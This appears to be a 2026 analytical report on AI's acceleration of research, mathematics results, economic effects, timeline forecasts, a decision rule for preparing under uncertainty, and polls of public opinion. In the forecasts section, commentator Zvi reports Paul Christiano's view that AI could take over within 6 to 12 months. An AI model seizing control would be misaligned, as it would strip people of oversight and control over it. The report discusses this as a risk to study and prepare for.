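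In November, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's jobs (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard it expects of an employee on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In hand-graded results, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. This gap matters for METR's estimate because Anthropic's index is a version of Epoch's. If two models with nearly equal scores can differ by 17 points on real work, an index that grows twice as fast need not mean that usefulness in research is also growing twice as fast.

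These tests don't directly contradict METR. A research team can double its pace with an assistant that writes code, runs experiments and finds bugs, even if people still choose the questions and recognise the good results. The tests are evidence against the view that AI could already run the whole research process. However, they used models at least a little behind the best internal ones, and the field is moving so fast that a failure in July is weak evidence of what models can't do in December.

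### Mathematics

In mathematics, AI has gone beyond what human experts had managed. Claude, with guidance from Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been unproven since 1859. The proof was released on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

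Ten weeks earlier OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of round-the-clock work by a single agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much originality to credit to the agents, but not how much work they did.

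These results strongly support MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that AI labour could speed up some fields enormously. They are weaker evidence about AI research itself, because a new training method, unlike a proof, needs expensive experiments with noisy results, and someone has to judge whether a small gain will survive at a larger scale. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, makes a similar point about office work in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Mollick found the model expert at many tasks but well behind people in important parts of others, and calls it "almost" AGI.

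### The economy

The figures are much less dramatic outside the laboratories. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and the share is rising gradually, according to Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, no more than before.

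Software is a useful case because its makers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra code probably wasn't worth much. In a survey of technical workers, METR distinguished speed from value because people with AI take on extra tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with, and measures of speed count these as gains.

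The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though total headcount had not discernibly dropped. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A general hiring slowdown could explain the Canadian pattern, but it less easily explains a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs in the same country. AI is probably hurting some young workers, but disruption across the labour market as a whole is far too small to justify emergency measures.

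One economic measure, revenue at the leading AI companies, did seem to be accelerating. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that this revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate rises even if neither company speeds up.

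### How both can be true

The people who build AI are also its most eager users. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 455* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier laboratories now code entirely through AI. They work on software, where mistakes are usually easy to find, and they can use a new model months before anyone else. A hospital or an insurer has none of these advantages. The economics writer James Pethokoukis argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) that a new record for AI working alone would not by itself persuade companies to hand over control to it.

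Even a useful technology has a small effect on national figures while few people use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of firms use AI for a fifth of their work and get 30% more out of that work. Total output rises by 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 1.5%. Spread over three years, that adds about half a percentage point to annual growth, which economists would struggle to separate from everything else that affects growth.

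The adoption and profit figures support the account of jobs and the economy in "AI as normal technology", while METR's estimate supports the view that change inside the laboratories is no longer ordinary. These findings don't contradict each other. A government that watched only unemployment and business surveys would have seen no sign of the acceleration at Anthropic. If it had relied on benchmarks alone, it would probably have expected far more lost jobs by now.

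### Why doubling one stage does not double the whole

The gap between code and finished software also appears in AI research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: four to write the code, three to wait for training runs, and three to decide what to try and what the results mean. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes eight weeks, and the team is 1.25 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take six weeks, and the team would be only 1.67 times as fast.

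When AI makes code quicker to write, researchers write more of it, for example to run extra checks, so the gain can be larger than this. Kwa accounts for the extra code with a standard formula from economics. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI multiplies their code output by *M*, their total output rises by a factor of *M*^0.5, assuming that AI helps with nothing else. Research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rough estimate from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, if computing power stays the same, the overall pace of research rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55.

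| Code output | Output per researcher | Overall pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12.4 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.5 times |

On these assumptions, doubling the code speeds up research by only a fifth, so research would need more than twelve times the code to go twice as fast. The eightfold figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, in which Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. The company warned that this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Kwa's rough central guess is that it uses 1.83 times as many, which would cut the true increase in code to about 4.4-fold and the overall research speed-up from 1.8 to about 1.5.

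Other estimates were lower still. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from the spring of 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, which implies an overall gain of about 1.3 at most under the same formula. METR's figure of 2 for October is plausible if the newest models helped a good deal more, but the formula can't be used to confirm it because nobody has measured the exponents well.

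If AI also made the other half of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the overall speed-up in the eightfold case would rise from about 1.8 to 1.9. Help with choosing experiments and interpreting results would speed up research more than another large increase in code, but the models lacked these skills in the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues.

### What would count as a self-improvement loop

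AI can speed up research without starting a sustained loop, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. If AI doubles the speed of research once and then adds nothing more because the remaining work is hard to automate, the pace in successive years is 1, 2, 2, 2. In a sustained loop, the pace might be 1, 2, 4, 8. After four years, the first case has produced seven years of progress at the old rate and the second has produced fifteen. But the two cases are identical through the second year, which is roughly where METR's data end.

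To show that a loop was under way, researchers would have to see the pace rise over several generations of models and establish that AI's contribution was the cause. Growing computing power makes the cause hard to establish. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which on Greenblatt's exponents multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 annually even if AI contributes nothing. New methods can also produce a temporary acceleration without any feedback from AI to AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of capability, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Finally, the gains would have to extend to work that is hard to grade, or the loop might only be producing models that are better at benchmarks.

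By this standard, nobody has publicly reported a sustained loop, though people have observed parts of one. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. In June, Anthropic said that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in work between major breakthroughs, but that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help. According to McCandlish's summary, METR likewise concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

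Ajeya Cotra's crunch time, which starts when AI has almost fully automated research at the leading company, has therefore probably not begun. If METR is right, Anthropic already meets a looser definition, such as a marked rise, caused largely by AI, in the pace of AI development. METR assessed only Anthropic, and nobody has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

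## Forecasts, and how to decide when they disagree

METR's data end roughly where an ordinary speed-up and a self-improvement loop would begin to look different, so we have to rely on forecasts for what comes next. Published forecasts of when AI will outperform human experts range from 2027 to the second half of the century. The forecasters have very different information, and some have money at stake.

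### Who expects what

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry figures. It also surveys "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. In April and May 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

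The "assuming" makes a difference. Multiplying through by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date at which AGI becomes as likely as not falls in the late 2050s. (Combining medians like this only approximates what any one expert believes.)

AI researchers as a group expect a similar milestone a little sooner. In December 2024 the research project AI Impacts ran the fourth round of a survey that began in 2016. The 1,580 respondents gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The date was 2061 in the first round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers took part. Those at frontier developers were probably under-represented, because their companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled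 from.

The AI Futures Project is far more alarmed. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. Its first milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Its second, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the first milestone in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of reaching the second before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress among them, had given a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030.

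They reached the new dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of picking promising ideas and experiments, gives the second half of 2027. Extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. When they kept only the simulated histories from their existing model of AI development that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

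The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a pace as fast as the one METR's report implies, and the group has no firm explanation of what went wrong. Keeping only the rare runs that fit that pace is a sensible way to update a sound model, but if the model is wrong in some deeper way, those runs may not help predict 2027.

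Others who take METR's findings seriously stop short of this forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. Zvi also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

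| Who, and when asked | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Its superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2042 |
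| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | Even odds by 2098 |
| Ajeya Cotra, October 2025 | AI beats the best human experts at every task done remotely by computer | Probably early 2030s |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces all of a company's AI researchers | Likely 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

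### Why the dates are hard to compare

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different milestones. An AI that replaces researchers at one company could exist well before one that beats good professionals in every office job. The institute's panel also had to predict when most of its members would agree that its milestone had been reached. The panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before METR reported on Anthropic. The AI Futures dates apply only if nobody slows AI development, and the group is urging everyone to slow it.

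Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI would very nearly meet the panel's definition of AGI, except perhaps for the cost limit, yet the forecasts for the two are about twenty years apart. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree widely about both timing and risk.

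The researchers' survey contains a stranger gap, of 56 years. Respondents said machines would do every task better and more cheaply by 2042, but couldn't take over every occupation until 2098. It is hard to see what could remain of an occupation once machines do all its tasks better and more cheaply, and the surveyors say they aren't sure why the dates differ. The gap was 69 years in the previous round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Sarma and colleagues add that wording alone can move an answer by 10 to 15 years for the same milestone. Dates from such surveys show roughly how researchers feel about AI's progress, but governments shouldn't base timetables on them.

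### Who has been right so far

Over the past year and a half, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 32% by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by the following September. The institute's panel had similar trouble forecasting METR's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In the spring survey, the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. One model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

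The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. The institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), and this happened in September 2026.

Forecasts one year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for that year with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points.

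Little evidence supports longer forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined a 2022 tournament and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other that the current trend would continue, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen. Superforecasters have real skill, but they earned their name on much shorter-range questions, so their record is very little evidence of how well they can forecast 2047. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* recounts a 2015 study which found that they judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

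The AI Futures Project has a record too. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. According to a discussion at Second Thoughts, the project's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was then only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while company revenue stood at 80% and later overtook the forecast. By November the group interpreted METR's report as showing the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Either research acceleration changed enormously within a year or people measure it badly, and probably both are true. The scenario got the general direction right, which few others did, but the project has found research acceleration, the scenario's most important variable, the hardest to track.

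In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the whole approach relies too much on benchmarks, using figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the models managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. If the real figure doubled every few months, even a hundredfold gap would close in seven doublings, but Naam finds that the figure grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October. This is the best evidence against the 2027 dates. It makes a company run entirely by AI researchers look further off than the benchmark curves imply, but it doesn't refute METR, since a model that can be trusted only with short tasks may still save a research team a lot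 of time.

### What insiders say

Executives of AI companies often say that superintelligence is near. Their statements are better read as testimony than as forecasts, because the executives rarely give probabilities but do describe things outsiders can't see.

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that the takeoff had started and that 2026 would likely bring systems able to reach novel insights. Results in mathematics in 2026 bear out the prediction about novel insights. The claim that the takeoff had started is vaguer, and is also consistent with an ordinary period of fast growth.

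Anthropic's Jack Clark was more specific. In a May 2026 lecture at Oxford, which he published in *Import AI 458*, he said that AI able to build its own successor could exist within two years, possibly sooner. He predicted that people and AI would together make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize in April 2027, and that AI would design its successors on its own in December 2028. He also said that when he returned from three months' leave, some colleagues had stopped writing code and mostly managed AI that wrote it. That observation deserves more weight than his predictions because he saw the change himself.

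Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November 2026 post that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will have great consequences. Common Dreams quotes the statistician Will Fithian, who broadly agreed with the post but pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the premise and said that the danger is the people who control the software.

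Insiders do know more, because they use models months before release, and METR's findings at Anthropic broadly matched what the companies had been saying. Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record, with only one of five settled predictions coming true. The misses include Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. But the ledger covers very few predictions and selects the most prominent, and a prediction counted as a miss can be nearly right. By May 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its models wrote 80% of its new code, according to the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future.

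They also have reasons to exaggerate. A company about to sell shares gains if investors believe that it will soon own the most valuable technology in history. Even sincere insiders are a selected group, since people who think superintelligence is close are more likely to take jobs building it. It helps to check whether a statement goes against the speaker's interests. Clark said that a coordinated global slowdown would likely be a good thing, which is awkward for a founder to say, though it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything while rivals carry on. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Giving up a job like that is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong about dates.

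### A thousandfold disagreement about growth

People also disagree about how much AGI would change once it came. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Ajeya Cotra for 80,000 Hours, gave the range of views among thoughtful people who have studied the question. The lowest estimate was that AGI would add 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth, and the highest was that growth would peak at 1,000% a year or more, enough to make the economy at least eleven times larger in twelve months.

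Cotra thinks each side starts from a simple reading of history. People who expect little change look at the past 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew by about 2% a year. Electricity, television, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, but none of them shows up as a jump in the growth rate. New technology seems to keep growth at 2%, and AI may simply be the next technology to do so.

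The people who expect an explosion look at the past 10,000 years. Growth in 3000 BC was perhaps 0.1% a year, so 2% is already a huge acceleration. They explain it by a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The loop weakened when richer families stopped having more children. If AI and robots could do all the work of making more AI and robots, it would start again, and only physical limits would cap the rate. (The slow side objects that figures for the ancient economy are too poor to rely on.)

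These people have talked to each other at length without converging. Cotra thinks this is because each side can explain why the other gets things wrong. Sceptics say that enthusiasts have predicted a boom from every new technology and have always overlooked the bottlenecks. Enthusiasts say that sceptics always assume bottlenecks, and that the specific ones they name might keep growth below 1,000%, but not as low as 2% or even 10%. Cotra, who leans towards the enthusiasts, admits that this account may not be perfectly balanced.

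If this is right, it explains why more argument doesn't help. Someone who already expects to hear many persuasive but mistaken stories about explosive growth learns almost nothing from another one. Evidence on which the two views make different predictions could help more, and Cotra suggests measuring how much AI speeds up software and AI research. Even that may not settle much, because people also disagree about what such measurements imply. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) therefore asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical results.

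Forecasts of AI's impact have risen slightly. The institute's panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts now give, on average, a 35% chance that AI will rank at least as high as agriculture.

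Differing forecasts are also part of why people fight over AI policy. Cotra observes that people who want to speed AI up often think its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like to cut that to 35. People who want to slow it down expect an upheaval within a year or so and would like to stretch that to ten years. Some people on opposite sides might therefore be content with much the same speed.

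### When acting now beats waiting

A government can't postpone its decision until the forecasters agree. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early, on limited evidence, may be useless or harmful, but if governments wait for strong evidence, they may act too late to protect anyone.

A little algebra shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the period is real, in the sense that decisive and hard-to-reverse choices about AI are coming soon. Preparing costs *C* and brings a benefit *B* if the period is real, and nothing otherwise. A government that waits pays only if a clear signal appears, but by then it has lost a share *d* of the benefit. The expected values are:

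- acting now: *pB* − *C*
- waiting: *p*[(1 − *d*)*B* − *C*]

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *pdB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting now is therefore better when

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *C*/(*dB*).

The left side is the odds that the period is real, and the right side is the money wasted if it isn't, divided by what we lose by waiting if it is. For illustration, suppose *C* = 1 and *B* = 20.

| Share of the benefit lost by waiting (*d*) | Act now if *p* is above |
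|---|---|
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 100% | 5% |

The cost and benefit are the same in every row, but the threshold falls from even odds to one in twenty. For a treaty that takes years to negotiate, *d* is large, and someone who thinks the period probably isn't real should still want to start. For payments to workers who lose their jobs, which a legislature with a working benefits system can raise fairly quickly, *d* may be small and waiting is reasonable. Much of the argument about dates matters less than it seems, because a policy with *d* at 25% makes sense to anyone whose *p* is above 17%.

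No published forecast gives *p* directly. The institute's panel puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%, but its experts also give a 35% chance that AI matches the importance of agriculture by 2040, so they evidently think the world could change enormously before AI meets their definition of AGI. As Sarma and colleagues note, an official can't tell from a 20% forecast whether any particular policy would help. That is a question about *B*, which gets far less attention than dates do.

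### What the rule leaves out

The derivation assumes that a clear signal will come. METR's November estimate is about as strong a signal as anyone has published, but it is imprecise and outsiders can't see much of the evidence behind it. Lifland moved his median by about three years after reading it, while Zvi had already made the big adjustment and changed little. If the signal reaches a government in time with probability *q*, waiting is worth only *pq*[(1 − *d*)*B* − *C*]. With *d* at 5% and *q* at 60%, the threshold for acting now falls from 50% to about 11%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (*Time*, 2026), Irving expects the answers to come only when it is too late. If so, *d* is close to 100% for the problems that matter most.

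Ignorance can also favor waiting, because a government that prepares early may prepare for the wrong thing. If this wastes a share *w* of the benefit, *d* in the rule becomes *d* − *w*. With *d* at 25% and *w* at 15%, the threshold rises from 17% to 33%, and if *w* is as large as *d*, waiting is better at any probability. Collingridge's dilemma is the trade-off between *d* and *w*, and *w* is highest for detailed rules written early.

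Some policies do damage if the period isn't real. Emergency powers might outlive their purpose, or licences might entrench a few companies. If that harm is *H*, the right side of the rule becomes (*C* + *H*)/(*dB* + *H*). A measure with a *C* of 1 and an *H* of 4 needs a *p* of 50%, instead of the 17% it would need if it did no harm. Other policies are worse because they backfire when the period is real, for instance a pause that only the careful companies observe. *B* may then be negative, and the more certain someone is that superintelligence is near, the stronger the case against the policy.

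Short timelines don't favour every kind of preparation either. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, an agency that takes five years to set up would offer almost no benefit, and only measures that work within months are worth starting for that purpose. Sarma and colleagues (who had language models draft most of their text, then checked and revised it) concede that events may overtake much of the preparation they describe if the most aggressive forecasts are correct, but they see this as a reason to hurry.

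Other measures are worth taking whichever forecast is right. Repairing software vulnerabilities or improving disease surveillance is useful even if AI is an ordinary technology, and if that everyday benefit exceeds the cost, the decision doesn't depend on *p*. Telling the Future makes a similar argument. It leaves open whether a singularity is coming, but argues that large numbers of capable AI agents will cause serious trouble in the next few years either way.

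Finally, there is usually an option between doing everything now and doing nothing. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, for which defence planners prepare without first agreeing on its probability, and they recommend contingency plans with triggers for reassessment. Suppose that drawing up a plan requires an outlay of 0.1 and reduces the share of the benefit lost by waiting from 25% to 5%. The plan then gains 4*p* compared with waiting unprepared, so it is worth having whenever *p* is above 2.5%. Full preparation beats planning and waiting only when *p* is above 45%. On these invented numbers, a contingency plan is the best choice for anyone whose *p* is between 2.5% and 45%, which includes many people who doubt that the period is real.

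The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected of AI and its governance by 2035. They disagreed about almost everything, but nearly all agreed that governments are failing to keep pace (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, 2026).

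## What the public understands and wants

An elected government that wanted to catch up with AI would need voters to put up with the downsides, and surveys give some idea of whether they would. The surveys measure what people know about current AI, what they expect from it, and what policy they want. None of these follows from the others, so someone can know very little about chatbots, think superintelligence is fifty years away and still want to ban it.

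### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff. Anthropic's report *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each group thought a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten of the staff expected AI to do research by itself by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared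 with at most 2% of the staff.

TecnoAndroid argues that if early access to the best models explained the gap, the staff should also have rated today's AI more highly than the public did. This is a fair point but not decisive, because the staff have watched a series of unreleased models and may have a better sense of the speed of progress. METR did find an acceleration at Anthropic that outsiders could easily have missed. The staff also work for a company whose value depends on what people expect from AI. The two groups may agree about today's AI partly by coincidence, since a public that was mostly guessing could also have arrived at a quarter.

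Americans who regularly use AI at work expect more from it than people who have never used it, but less than Anthropic's staff do. Among these regular users, 56% thought that by 2030 AI could do at least seven of eight listed tasks, which ranged from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The figure was 28% for people who had never used AI and 96% for Anthropic's staff.

Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong among the staff and the public. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. If so, people who come to expect more capable AI may soon start to worry more about jobs too.

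Some people may already be changing their minds. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults about the Nobel-level discovery again in September, 44% now expected it by 2030, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Results from samples this large would rarely differ by more than about two points by chance. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof that month, but nobody has shown that the news caused the rise.

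### Superintelligence soon, but not in my job

The public sometimes expects faster progress than experts do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, commissioned a poll of 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025. After reading short descriptions of the terms, 49% expected "expert-level" AI within two years and the same share expected superhuman AI within five (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025)). The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. However, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that Swedes thought transformative AI unlikely, and that those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later. Self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test of knowledge, and few people outside the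 field have had reason to form a view about dates.

Expectations about work are more consistent, at least in general terms. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of 3,488 US adults surveyed in June 2026 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, in an October survey of more than 7,300 adults for Axios and the research company CivicScience, people expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. Yet only 5% of US workers in the Morning Consult survey thought AI would be able to do 80% or more of their own work by 2030. Part of the contrast comes from the different periods the questions covered. Many people probably also find it easier to imagine AI replacing someone else than replacing them.

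### Stop, slow down or carry on

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Meghan Markle and five Nobel laureates. The headline figure from the institute's poll, released alongside the statement, was that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable.

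That figure combines two groups who want different things. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% would never allow superintelligence and 34% would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe. Both groups could support the statement, because its ban is conditional too, but only the 30% oppose superintelligence whatever the evidence. A company that believed it could prove its system safe might also claim the 34% as supporters. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its director, Anthony Aguirre, said that the institute had asked "humanity" whether the companies' plans were acceptable and that people thought they weren't, but the institute had polled only 2,000 Americans.

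Three national polls from September 2026 show how much people's answers depend on the options they are given. CBS News and YouGov found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but that very few wanted to stop it completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*). Less than two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety. Public opinion had probably not changed in between, but Quinnipiac's option was a delay rather than a ban, and many more people will accept a delay. In the third poll, the AP-NORC Center simply asked about the pace of development, and 64% called it too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

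| Sponsor | Dates and sample | What the poll asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 US adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once proven safe |
| CBS News, with YouGov | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 US adults | Whether to stop or slow AI development | Slow it; very few would stop it completely |
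| AP-NORC Center (Labow) | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | What AI companies should do about the pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac University | The same poll | Compulsory independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

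Two older polls show a similar effect. In 2023, 49% of respondents to the AIMS survey said AI development was too fast and 30% said the pace was fine, while 72% of respondents to a poll for the AI Policy Institute that year preferred to slow it down (*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*). Some people who would call the current pace fine evidently prefer a slower one when a pollster offers it. For the same reason, the difference between 49% in the AIMS survey and 64% in AP-NORC's should not be read as a trend. Pew's figures are better for tracking change because Pew has repeated the same question since 2021. Over that time, the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI has risen from 37% to 52%.

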